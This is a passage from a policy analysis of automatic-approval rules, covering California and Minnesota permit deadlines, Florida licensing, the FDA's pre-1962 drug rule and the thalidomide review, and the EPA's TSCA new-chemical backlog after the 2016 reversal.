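The Court of Appeal took a more generous view of notice in 2021, in *Linovitz Capo Shores LLC v. California Coastal Commission*. According to Justia's summary, the owners of beachfront mobile homes in San Clemente had remodelled them, some adding a second storey, with permits from the state housing department. In 2014 the California Coastal Commission, which regulates building along the shore, told them the work was illegal without its permission too. The owners faced having to demolish the additions and sought permits for the finished work.

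The commission's staff warned in a report that the commission had to act at its July 2016 meeting unless the owners withdrew their applications. The commission held the hearing but did not approve or reject the applications, and the two sides later disagreed about whether the owners had withdrawn them. The trial court found that the owners had not. The Court of Appeal held that the owners did need the commission's permits but had obtained them automatically when the deadline passed, so the additions could stay.

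The commission argued that the public had not received proper notice of an automatic approval. The court held that ordinary notice of the hearing was enough and refused to follow *Mahon*, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The old statute required public notice but did not require the notice to mention automatic approval. Golub (2021), in *Court of Appeal Enforces Permit Streamlining Act in California Coastal Zone*, wrote that the ruling made the Act more effective across the state. The due process question was fairly easy, however, because the public had received notice of a hearing and could speak at it, and it would be harder if a city never scheduled one.

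#### After the notice condition

AB 130 removed the notice condition on 30 June 2025. Permits are now deemed approved as soon as the deadline passes, according to *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*, a memo from the Coastal Commission's executive director (Huckelbridge, 2025). The property law firm Cox Castle called the old notice process cumbersome and said the change gave the new 30-day and 60-day deadlines real force.

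Under the current section 65956 in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the agency must still give notice and hold a hearing where other laws require them. The applicant can sue to compel either step if the agency has not taken it at least 60 days before the deadline, which on a 60-day clock is the first day. An applicant might sue for a hearing because a permit granted without one is easier to attack later. Neighbours have no matching right under this section and may not know that anyone has applied.

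It is unclear whether *Horn* allows automatic approval when the neighbours have had no notice. In the Santa Barbara case, the judge rejected the neighbours' claim for two reasons. The first was that they had already objected in writing, at hearings and through three appeals. The second was that due process does not apply to automatic approval, because it takes effect by law and no official exercises any discretion. The first reason is persuasive on those facts. The second is hard to reconcile with *Horn*, because it would let a city avoid its duty to hear the neighbours by ignoring an application until the deadline passed.

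*Horn* does leave room for automatic approval in simpler cases. The court said neighbours have no constitutional right to a hearing when an official only applies objective standards, or when the effect on their land is slight. Missing the new 60-day deadline for projects that need only a check against fixed standards should therefore raise fewer objections than missing a deadline on a design that officials must judge.

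Some neighbours near the coast can also object after a permit is automatically approved. Huckelbridge reminded cities that a local coastal permit approved this way can still be appealed to the Coastal Commission where the law allows. Once a city determines that a permit was automatically approved, it has seven days to notify the commission and anyone entitled to notice. The Streamlining Act's deadlines do not apply to the appeal, but the commission must meet separate ones.

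### Minnesota's 60 days

Minnesota's 60-day clock covers written requests to a city, county or state agency about zoning, septic systems and a few other matters, under section 15.99 in the Minnesota Legislature's *Time Deadline for Agency Action* (2025). The clock normally starts with the application, even when other reviews must follow.

In Minnesota, an incomplete application restarts the clock only if the agency writes to the applicant within 15 business days and identifies the missing information. The agency can take up to 60 extra days if it gives written reasons before the initial 60-day period ends. A longer extension needs the applicant's agreement. If another law requires a process, such as environmental review, that makes a decision within 60 days impossible, the agency gets 60 days after the process ends. In California, by contrast, a city usually has no deadline until it has made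 its environmental decision.

The extension reduces the pressure for a protective denial on day 59, though it may only move that pressure to day 119. Under the statute, a council's failed motion to approve also counts as a denial, provided that the members who voted against it state their reasons on the record. The applicant may then resubmit the same request immediately.

#### What a missed deadline can approve

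In 2000, Richard Breza filled 5,737 square feet of wetland in Minnetrista. The work required a permit, and when Breza asked for an exemption, the city failed to respond within 60 days. Breza argued that the missed deadline automatically approved the whole request. The Court of Appeals disagreed because the law allowed the city to exempt no more than 400 square feet. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that result in *Breza v. City of Minnetrista* (2006).

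State officials had meanwhile ordered Breza to restore the other 5,337 square feet, according to Counsel Stack's *Breza v. City of Minnetrista* (2006). The ruling protects the public from approvals that no official had the power to grant. It also makes automatic approval less certain for applicants, who must judge whether the city could lawfully have approved their application. If they are wrong, they may have to undo finished work.

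Minnesota's courts have also been lenient about what counts as a timely denial. In *Hans Hagen Homes v. City of Minnetrista*, the state's Supreme Court held that a denial is complete when the city votes. Cook County later rejected a rezoning request without giving written reasons in time, and the applicant claimed automatic approval. Iowa State University Extension's *Failure to provide written reasons for rezoning denial within statutory deadline* reports that the lack of reasons did not invalidate the denial. A city short of time can therefore vote before it writes its reasons, but a weak explanation may hurt it in court. Burkett's *Land Use Decisions* advises cities to adopt written findings that apply the legal standard to the facts, and not to rely on emotional or unsupported opposition.

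The courts have read the law more broadly. Many cities assume it does not cover building permits, but Bench + Bar of Minnesota (2022) warns that some permits may be close enough to zoning to qualify. At least one trial court has refused to dismiss a claim that the law applied to a building permit. A separate statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Time Limitation*, grants a state licence automatically if the agency has not acted within 60 days of receiving a complete application.

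### Florida's 90 days

Section 120.60 of Florida's statutes sets a general rule for state agencies. It defines a licence broadly enough to include many permits, registrations and certificates, so it can cover both a psychologist's licence and permission to build on a wetland. An agency has 30 days to point out errors or ask for missing information, and 90 days from receiving a complete application to approve or deny it, unless another law sets a shorter limit. If the agency misses the decision deadline, the application counts as approved. A formal hearing before an administrative judge pauses the clock, and if the judge recommends denial, the application cannot be approved by default.

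The statute includes several safeguards for licences deemed approved without a full review, though none of them replaces that review. Where a profession requires an examination, as psychology does, the applicant must still pass it. The agency may still attach reasonable conditions that the law authorizes. The applicant must also notify the agency's clerk in writing before relying on the approval, much as a wireless company must notify a city under the FCC's rules.

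Florida courts, like Minnesota's, have had to determine when an agency has made its decision. In *Sumner v. Department of Professional Regulation* (1990), an appeals court appears to have accepted a licensing board's vote within the 90 days as a timely denial, even though the board issued its written order later. If a vote is enough, a board can avoid automatic approval before its full reasons are ready.

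### Paying for a private plan checker

For small residential buildings, California also lets applicants pay someone else to review their plans if the city is slow. The Streamlining Act mainly covers planning approval, which settles whether a project may go ahead on a site. The builder then needs a building permit, for which the city checks detailed plans against safety codes. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 253* (2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025, applies to this second stage. It covers buildings with up to ten homes and no occupied floor more than 40 feet above the ground.

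Once an application is complete, the city must estimate how long it will take to check the plans. If the estimate is more than 30 business days, or if 30 business days pass without a finding that the plans comply, the applicant may hire a licensed engineer or architect who is also certified to check plans. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the permit or in preparing the plans, and must state under penalty of perjury whether the plans comply. The city then has ten business days to issue the permit or explain what is wrong. If it does neither and the reviewer found that the plans comply, the permit counts as approved.

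This is still deemed approval, but by then a qualified person has read the plans, and the city keeps the power to refuse them. Under the previous law, applicants could ask a slow city to hire an outside checker, but the city could decline if it decided nobody suitable was available. Now the applicant makes the choice. That avoids one source of delay, but reviewers may worry about losing future work if they are strict. The threat of a perjury charge or a lost licence should discourage outright dishonesty, but it may do less to stop a reviewer from deciding every doubtful point in the client's favour.

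The law also protects the city from liability for issuing or refusing these permits. The applicant must cover the city's liability for any injury or damage from construction that follows the privately checked plans. Officials therefore have less reason to refuse a permit for fear of a lawsuit, but also less reason to check the private reviewer's report closely.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 253* (2025) attributes delays partly to short-staffed and underfunded building departments. Some councils hesitate to raise permit fees because builders and residents would complain. According to the analysis, private review could worsen the shortage by moving business and expertise out of local government, and funding the departments properly might be a more direct solution. The City of Menifee objected to automatic approval after ten business days, which it feared could let unsafe plans through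 when a case was complex or staff were scarce. The legislature states in its findings that private reviewers should add to public plan checking, not replace it. The law expires in 2036.

*New California Law to Issue Housing Permits in 30 Days* (2025), from California YIMBY, the housing group that sponsored the bill, predicts that permit times will fall from many months to four weeks. That is possible if the city says at the start that it will need more than 30 business days, because the applicant can then hire a private reviewer at once. If the reviewer takes two weeks and the city uses its full ten business days for final review, the total is four weeks. But if the city promises to finish on time and fails, the applicant waits six weeks before hiring a reviewer, and the same two steps bring the total to ten weeks.

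### How often applicants win by default

These laws and court cases don't show how often applicants receive automatic approval or whether it speeds up permits. Court cases involve disputed approvals, so they leave out permits that nobody challenged. They also leave out decisions that officials made on time because they feared the deadline, which may be the rule's largest effect. Approvals are also hard to count because a claim can come long after the deadline. By the Santa Barbara homeowner's reckoning, the deadline had passed 17 months before anybody claimed the approval, so a survey of claims in 2024 would have missed it.

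From April 2027, California cities must report how many residential building permits their own staff reviewed, how many went to private reviewers under AB 253, and how many employees worked on permits. They do not have to report how long each permit took or how many gained approval because the city missed its ten-day deadline. Even if they did, it would be hard to isolate the effect of automatic approval, because in 2025 California also exempted many housing projects from environmental review and shortened several deadlines.

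## New drugs from 1938 to 1962: automatic approval and thalidomide

From 1938 to 1962, a company could start selling a new medicine in the United States if the FDA did nothing about its application for 60 days. Congress ended this rule after the agency narrowly kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Thalidomide was never approved automatically, so the case is a less clear warning against the rule than it may seem. A similar rule still applies when companies test new drugs on people in clinical trials.

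### How an application took effect

Until 1938 a company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a medicine for infections, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked only the product's appearance, flavour and smell. At least 73 people died, and perhaps more than 90, according to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", a term for solutions that contain alcohol, and it contained none.

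Congress considered two defaults in response. A bill that the Senate passed in May 1938 would have kept a drug of unproven safety off the market until the government found that it was "not unsafe". The text that became law came from a House bill, and it let the drug go on sale if officials did nothing. One likely reason is that the FDA then mainly looked for bad products that were already on sale. Cavers, who had helped draft the first version of the law in 1933, doubted that Congress would have accepted a full licensing system or that the government was ready to run one.

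Section 505 of the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required a company to file an application with a new drug's safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Under section 505(c), the application took effect "on the sixtieth day after the filing" unless the FDA acted before then. The agency could postpone that date up to the 180th day after filing by writing to the company. To refuse the application, it had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

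The FDA could refuse an application without proof of harm if the tests were inadequate, if they did not show that the drug was safe, or if the agency had too little information to decide. Once the application took effect, the burden shifted to the agency, which could suspend the drug only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only if new tests or experience with patients showed that the drug was unsafe or if the application contained an untrue statement. A gap in the evidence was therefore enough to stop a drug only until the 60-day deadline.

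### Thirteen thousand applications and a dozen doctors

The FDA received more than 6,000 applications in the law's first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, or about 540 a year, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history. When Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the agency in August 1960, about 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed the applications, and several worked half-time. Even if 13 officers had all worked full-time, each would have had to handle around 40 applications a year.

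Kelsey describes the work in her *Autobiographical Reflections*, published by the FDA. The pay was low for a physician, and many reviewers left for the drug companies. But applications were much shorter than they later became. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city telephone book, while later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes. A chemist and a pharmacologist also reviewed each application.

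Because a missed deadline meant approval, the office had a reminder on day 59 of every application to check that somebody had written to the company about any concerns. Kelsey had heard from colleagues of only one application that took effect because somebody forgot it. This suggests that the FDA almost never lost track of a deadline, though the account is secondhand and leaves out any applications that reviewers read too quickly to finish on time.

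### The thalidomide review

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati filed its application on 12 September 1960, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. It planned to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were already taking a million doses a day. Kelsey's supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, so they gave the application to her, their newest medical officer. It was only the second she had handled.

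All three reviewers found problems. Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might have survived large doses only because they absorbed little of it.

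On 10 November Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. This was day 59 counting from the filing date, the last day the FDA could prevent automatic approval. The letter restarted the 60-day clock without refusing the application.

Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* presents this option as a loophole that Kelsey learned about from a friend, the FDA whistleblower Barbara Moulton. In Kelsey's account, it was a normal part of the job, and the chemists taught the medical officers how to write such letters. Reviewers had to list specific deficiencies, and they considered it unfair to set a file aside as incomplete just to gain time. Section 505 does not mention restarting the clock. The practice presumably rested on the idea that an application was not properly filed until the company supplied the required reports.

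Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned repeatedly, and in December he brought new data to Washington, but the data did not satisfy the reviewers. In January 1961 he complained to Kelsey's superiors. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company also threatened to go to the head of the FDA, but that Kelsey had the full support of her colleagues and superiors.

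In late January or early February, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who reported that some patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time had developed nerve damage, with painful tingling in their hands and feet. When Kelsey asked Murray about the letter on 23 February, he admitted that he had seen it too. On 25 May she wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage but had not disclosed it openly in the application.

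The nerve damage led the reviewers to ask about pregnancy, since a drug that could injure an adult within a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It would not run a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 the company brought its investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for approval. According to Kelsey, the investigators stopped criticizing the agency when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because there was no evidence that it was. Merrell had already missed one Christmas, which it considered the best season for sedatives, and was anxious to start selling before the next.

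On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, almost 18 months after filing it. Swann told WTOP, in *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies*, that the clock had restarted several times by then.

#### The patients who received it anyway

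Merrell did not need an approved application to give thalidomide to American patients. The 1938 law exempted drugs meant only for research by qualified experts, and the company used the exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026). The FDA knew of 30 or 40 doctors testing the drug, but when it asked for a full list in April 1962, it received more than 1,000 names. Merrell had told some of the doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much with records.

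These doctors gave thalidomide to as many as 20,000 people, including more than 600 pregnant women. The FDA identified 17 affected births in the United States, about ten of them linked to Merrell's tablets and the rest to thalidomide from abroad. Swann said in 2024 that recent research suggested there were many more. Stricter rules for approving drugs for sale would not have prevented the injuries from Merrell's tablets, because the company supplied them under the research exemption.

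### Did the default nearly release the drug?

Thalidomide would have gone on sale automatically if the FDA had not rejected it in time, as popular accounts such as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) stress. This makes automatic approval look reckless. But the FDA did act in time, and it could keep doing so only because a reviewer was able to restart the clock and chose to.

Postponement alone would not have been enough, because the FDA's power to postpone would have run out on 11 March 1961, 180 days after filing and more than eight months before the agency learned of the birth defects. The FDA would then have had to formally refuse the application. The poor safety tests gave it legal grounds, but if Merrell had asked for a hearing, the agency would have had to defend its decision against a company whose drug was selling well across Europe. It might have won, but sending an "incomplete"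 letter was much easier.

If thalidomide had gone on sale in November 1960, the FDA would have needed evidence of harm to take it off the market. The nerve damage might have led only to a warning label. Even after the news from Germany, some specialists were slow to accept that thalidomide had caused the birth defects. American women could easily have taken the drug for a year or more before the agency was able to stop its sale.

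Requiring explicit approval before sale would have removed the risk of thalidomide reaching the market because of a forgotten file, but not the risk of a careless approval. Kelsey's supervisors expected no problems, and a less demanding reviewer could have approved the drug under either system. Automatic approval is most dangerous when nobody reads an application in time. Three people had read this one, and Kelsey recalled not having too much work at first. The historian Warsh (2018) notes that heroic accounts of the story often leave out the team and the new professional standards it applied.

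The restarts also removed most of the benefit of automatic approval to an applicant. Merrell had no date by which it could count on a decision, and no refusal to appeal. That was fortunate in this case, but an agency could treat the maker of a safe and useful drug the same way.

California limits this kind of delay by barring cities from adding to their first list of missing items. Under that rule, Kelsey could not have called the application incomplete over nerve damage or use in pregnancy, because those concerns came up only after the first letter, though the FDA could still have formally refused the drug. A strict completeness rule makes a deadline more dependable for applicants, but it is risky when reviewers are still learning what to ask.

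### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first because of high prices, and had met strong opposition to a reform bill. In July 1962 his staff gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*. Congress passed the bill that October.

Under the 1938 law, nobody could sell a new drug "unless an application" was effective. The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed the default mainly by replacing this phrase with "unless an approval of an application". A company now needed a decision in its favour and could no longer start selling just because time had passed.

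Congress gave the FDA 180 days either to approve the drug or to offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved, though the company could agree to a longer period. A company that wanted a hearing had 30 days to ask for one, and the hearing normally had to begin within the following 90. Missing the 180-day deadline had no automatic consequence, so applicants rather than patients now bore the risk of delay. Barr Laboratories faced the same problem in 1991 under a similar deadline for generic drugs. The FDA has since agreed to review targets in return for industry fees. Missing a target does not approve a drug, but the targets raise a separate question about whether hurried decisions are safe.

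Congress also let the head of the department suspend an approved drug immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if the drug posed an "imminent hazard to the public health". If the 1938 law had contained this power, a mistaken automatic approval would have been less dangerous, although officials would still have needed to recognize the hazard.

Companies now also had to show that a new drug worked. Reviewers later examined the drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective. The old law had required proof of safety only, so this finding is not evidence that automatic approval had failed.

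### The 30-day rule for clinical trials

In separate provisions on research, the 1962 law allowed the FDA to require animal tests and other safety information before a company gave an experimental drug to people. It also required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions. The agency issued detailed rules in 1963.

Under the current section 505(i), a clinical trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*, an order that blocks or stops a trial. If a company files on 1 June and hears nothing, it may give the drug to its first volunteer on 1 July, provided that an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and ethics of research on people, has approved the trial. The board's silence does not count as approval, so someone outside the company must have considered the trial even if the FDA has not.

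| | Sales, 1938–1962 | Sales under the 1962 law | Clinical trials today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the FDA to act | 60 days, or up to 180 if it postponed | 180 days, or longer by agreement | 30 days |
| If the FDA does nothing | The company may sell the drug | The company must wait | The trial may begin |
| Power to stop the activity later | Suspension after an opportunity for a hearing | The same, or immediate suspension for an imminent hazard | A hold, which can take effect immediately |

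The difference in defaults is better explained by the harm a mistake can do. A mistake about a trial usually harms fewer people than a mistake about a medicine on sale, and is easier to correct. The harm from delay does not explain the difference, because delaying an effective medicine can lead to more deaths than delaying a trial, yet the company that wants to sell the medicine must wait.

A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, and even a late one seldom involves more than a few thousand, but a drug on sale can reach millions within months. Trial participants should know that the drug is experimental, while patients with a prescription reasonably assume that somebody has established that it is safe.

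Researchers also watch trial participants closely and must report serious problems. If an unexpected reaction that may be due to the drug is fatal or life-threatening, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. Once a drug is on sale, patients are scattered among many doctors, who may not connect an injury with the drug. Thalidomide had been on sale in West Germany for about four years before doctors there established the link to birth defects.

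The FDA can put a trial on hold by telephone, before or after it starts. Among the permitted reasons is that the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The power to act on missing information at any point is the main difference from the 1938 rule, under which the agency lost that power once the application took effect. A reviewer who finds a gap in a trial application on day 40 can still stop the trial, although some volunteers may already have taken the drug.

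These protections depend on companies keeping trials small and reporting honestly. Merrell's supposed research on thalidomide involved thousands of patients but produced few proper records. After 1962 Kelsey ran the branch that reviewed trial applications. The branch began with 12 or 13 physicians and two or three hundred files. Staff who checked researchers' work found poor records and sometimes falsified data. In the mid-1960s the FDA again learned only afterwards how many investigators had received an experimental drug, this time a solvent called DMSO.

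## New chemicals: how the United States reversed its default in 2016

From 1976 to 2016, an American company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency stepped in. About four in five new chemicals went on the market without a formal assessment of their risks. In 2016 Congress reversed the default, as it had for drugs in 1962, and companies must now wait for the EPA's decision however late it comes. By May 2026, more than 300 notices had been pending for over a year. Congress also gave the EPA far more work with little extra money, so the new default explains only part of the delay.

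### Ninety days' notice

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial chemicals such as solvents, coatings and the ingredients of plastics. Chemicals already in use went onto an inventory, mostly without a safety review, and any chemical not on it counted as new. Under the original section 5, set out in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before producing a new chemical. It had to include any health and environmental data it had, but usually did not have to run new tests.

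The EPA could extend the 90-day review to 180 days for good cause, but it had trouble stopping a chemical. It had to find both that data were missing and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large amounts. It could then propose an order limiting or banning production, but only if at least 45 days remained in the review period. If the company filed detailed objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the EPA normally had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

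### The 80% that the EPA let through

Before 2016, EPA made a formal risk finding on about 20% of notices, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The agency "dropped" the other 80% from review and allowed the chemicals onto the market.

The EPA may have reviewed a notice before dropping it. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) explains that the EPA screened new chemicals and concentrated on those most likely to be dangerous. *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* (2026) gives a less reassuring account. Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law as a Senate aide and ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, says that staff sometimes took a quick look and felt confident that a chemical was safe, but at other times knew too little to be sure, and the 90 days ran out before they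 could act.

Freedhoff gave no figures for the two groups, and the case against the old rule depends heavily on those figures. If reviewers quickly cleared most of the 80%, the default let a small staff spend its time on the riskiest chemicals. If many passed because the deadline expired, companies were selling chemicals that nobody had judged safe.

Freedhoff also suggested that if the 2016 rules had always been in place, they might have prevented some of the country's toxic waste sites, contaminated drinking water and lead poisoning. That seems to overstate their effect, because lead and many other pollutants were in use long before 1976, and a stricter test for new chemicals would not have removed them.

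Others think the old system was closer to the present one than the 80% figure implies. Some commenters on EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) argued that the 2016 law had made only minor changes to the programme. The EPA disagreed, but Freedhoff recalls that the agency's technical advice to Congress during the negotiations was that the new provisions would simply write existing practice into law. Some of the agency's career staff were shocked when they read the final text.

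### The reversal

Under section 2604(a)(3) of the current U.S. Code, the EPA must review every notice and decide how risky the chemical is. A company may start production without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the agency lacks the information to judge, or finds there may be such a risk, it must issue an order limiting or banning production as far as safety requires. Missing data alone are now enough for an order, and a company can no longer block one just by objecting. The review period is still 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension.

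Under section 2604(a)(4), if the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee. It still has to make the decision, and the company has to wait for it.

Suppose a company wants to make a new solvent and has no tests of what happens to people who breathe it.

| Stage | 1976 law | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|
| The company files | It sends the data it has | It sends the data it has and pays a fee |
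| A reviewer notices the missing tests on day 40 | The EPA may propose an order if it also finds a possible risk or large exposure, but usually has to go to court if the company objects | The EPA must impose whatever limits safety requires |
| A reviewer notices them on day 60 | The EPA must extend the review or go straight to court | The company cannot start until the EPA has dealt with the problem |
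| Day 90 passes and nobody has opened the file | The company may start production | The company waits, and the EPA owes it a refund |
| Day 400, still no decision | The company may have been selling the solvent for ten months | The company is still waiting |

The old default lasted longer for chemicals made in small amounts. A company planning to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for an exemption from the full review, and exemption applications of all kinds make up more than half of the new-chemical submissions the EPA receives. The agency's rules began requiring its approval before production starts under this low-volume exemption in January 2025. Those rules also exclude PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that is expensive to clean up, from the exemption. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion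 Draft* (2026), Senator Jeff Merkley said that 600 PFAS had come through the low-volume exemption.

### A refund for a late decision

The refund costs the EPA money when the agency misses its deadline, but it does little for the applicant. The fee for a new chemical was $16,000 from 2018 and has been $37,000 since 2024, with a discount of about 80% for small businesses. A manufacturer with an idle plant would much rather have a decision than a refund.

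Refunds also come out of the budget for reviews. Refunding 100 full fees would cost $3.7 million. In most years from 2019 to 2024, the EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in TSCA fees of all kinds, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the agency is late because it has too few scientists, heavy refunds would leave it less money to hire more.

The EPA can refuse a refund by certifying that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process. The clock also stops if the agency suspends a review at the company's request, for example while the company prepares more data. Some companies repeatedly requested 15-day suspensions until the 2024 rules allowed informal requests for up to 30 days. In *Comments on Reforms to TSCA*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the EPA often relies on repeated suspensions. A company may feel it has to agree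 to them, as a developer may when a city asks for more time, because refusing risks an order based on incomplete evidence.

### How large the backlog is

The EPA publishes how many notices it receives and completes each fiscal year (October to September). Subtracting the running total completed from the running total received gives the number still pending.

| Fiscal year | Valid notices received | Completed or withdrawn | Of these, cleared without restrictions | Pending at year's end |
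|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 574 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 415 |

On 1 April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices and 137 exemption applications under review, a total of 564. The total has changed little since. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives 584 for January 2026 and 571 for 1 June.

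In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 (92%) were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The 92% overstates how often the EPA is late because it covers only pending cases, so reviews that finish quickly drop out of the count.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the share finished on time. They imply that 109 pending notices were between 90 days and a year old. At the 2024 rate, companies would have filed about 145 notices in the months when those were submitted. About three-quarters of these were therefore still pending, so at most a quarter can have received a decision within 90 days. The estimate would change if companies filed at a different rate in 2025 and 2026, but the EPA clearly misses the deadline in most cases.

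### What caused the delays

Under the old law a backlog like this could not build up. After 180 days at most, the company could start production unless the EPA had acted, and the notice left the queue whether or not the EPA had finished reviewing it. Part of the backlog therefore consists of unfinished reviews that the old default would have hidden. The new default may also have slowed the agency by removing the fear of letting a bad chemical through on day 90, though it is hard to say by how much.

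The backlog then fell by more than half and rose again while the default stayed the same, so the default cannot explain those changes. The backlog fell partly because companies filed half as many notices in fiscal 2019 as in 2018. The American Chemistry Council attributes the long decline in filings to the 2016 law and uncertainty about review times. But filings dropped most sharply in the year that began when the $16,000 fee took effect, and the EPA accepts that higher fees tend to go with fewer notices.

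The agency also completed a much larger share of cases without restrictions in 2019 (two-thirds) than in 2023 (20 of 145). Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who testified for an industry coalition, told the Senate that the agency now restricts 85% to 90% of new chemicals because it reads "may present an unreasonable risk" far too broadly. A stricter reading probably does slow reviews, because writing and negotiating a restriction takes longer than clearing a chemical. These figures are not enough to judge whether the EPA was too lenient in 2019 or too strict in 2023.

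Congress's requirement that the EPA make a finding on every notice mattered more. The EPA estimates that this increased its workload about fivefold, but Congress kept the 90-day limit. Congress also ordered the agency to evaluate chemicals already on the market and set deadlines for those evaluations.

For years after the 2016 change, the EPA's spending on its main chemical risk programme barely rose. It averaged $59.7 million a year from 2016 to 2022, compared with $58.6 million in 2014. Early in the Biden administration, Freedhoff told Congress that the new chemicals programme had about half the resources it needed. According to Freedhoff, the EPA's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also noted chronic shortfalls.

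Funding rose to $82.8 million in 2023 and 2024, and the number of completed notices rose from 145 in 2023 to 216 in 2024. Funding rose again in 2025, to $96.4 million, but the EPA finished fewer reviews than in 2024. About a quarter of the agency's staff left over roughly that period. The part of its chemicals office that administers TSCA lost about 40 of some 360 people, and the wider office lost 8 of its 16 division directors. The Congressional Research Service cautions that more money may not speed up the most complex reviews, and new staff take time to train. Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* reports that corrective actions on the new chemicals division's workforce and workload were still pending in November 2025.

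If Congress had required a finding on every notice but kept the old default, the EPA would probably have been late about as often, and the unassessed chemicals would have gone on sale. If it had required approval but let the agency clear familiar chemicals after a quick review, the queue would probably be much shorter. The default mainly determined whether an impossible workload would expose the public to unassessed chemicals or make manufacturers wait.

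### Industry's complaint and the reply

Manufacturers say that these delays are driving the development of new chemicals abroad. Senator Kevin Cramer told the hearing of one company that labels its latest products "non-TSCA" because it develops them for every market except the United States. He also said that Europe and Asia take less than three months to approve the specialised chemicals that chipmakers use in small amounts in sealed equipment. Delay can also harm health and the environment when a new chemical really is safer than the one it would replace, because the older chemical stays in use during the review.

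Engler said the coalition wanted predictable dates and clearer standards, but he did not ask for automatic approval. He said the coalition had taken no position on the 90-day limit and did not "want bad decisions faster".

The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes weakening the law, replies that companies cause most of the delays. The EPA's figures support the weaker claim that companies cause some of them. Of the 427 notices pending on 1 April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order, and the other 291 were with the EPA. Some companies may put off signing because they object to the terms. Late information also creates extra work. In the six months to March 2025, almost a third of the assessments that the EPA completed were rework, such as revisions to account for new data from the applicant.

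Health and environmental advocates also dispute that the law makes fast reviews impossible. Under Biden the EPA moved chipmaking chemicals to the front of the queue and standardised their assessment, and according to Freedhoff it reviewed them in about a third of the usual time. Moving them ahead presumably made other applicants wait longer, but standard methods for families of similar chemicals save work for everybody, and Engler praised them too.

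Douglas Troutman, the EPA's current chemicals chief, says the backlog grew steadily over four years because officials in the previous administration "chose to focus their efforts in other places" (Kelleher 2026, *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms*). The backlog did grow from 2021 to 2023, but it shrank in 2024.

### Proposals to change the consequence of lateness

Republicans in both chambers published drafts in early 2026 to revise the law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would still require a company to wait for a decision. It would keep the refund and require the head of the EPA to personally issue a written explanation for each late decision. It would also cap voluntary suspensions at 180 days and let the agency refuse a refund over an applicant's delay only if the delay was intentional.

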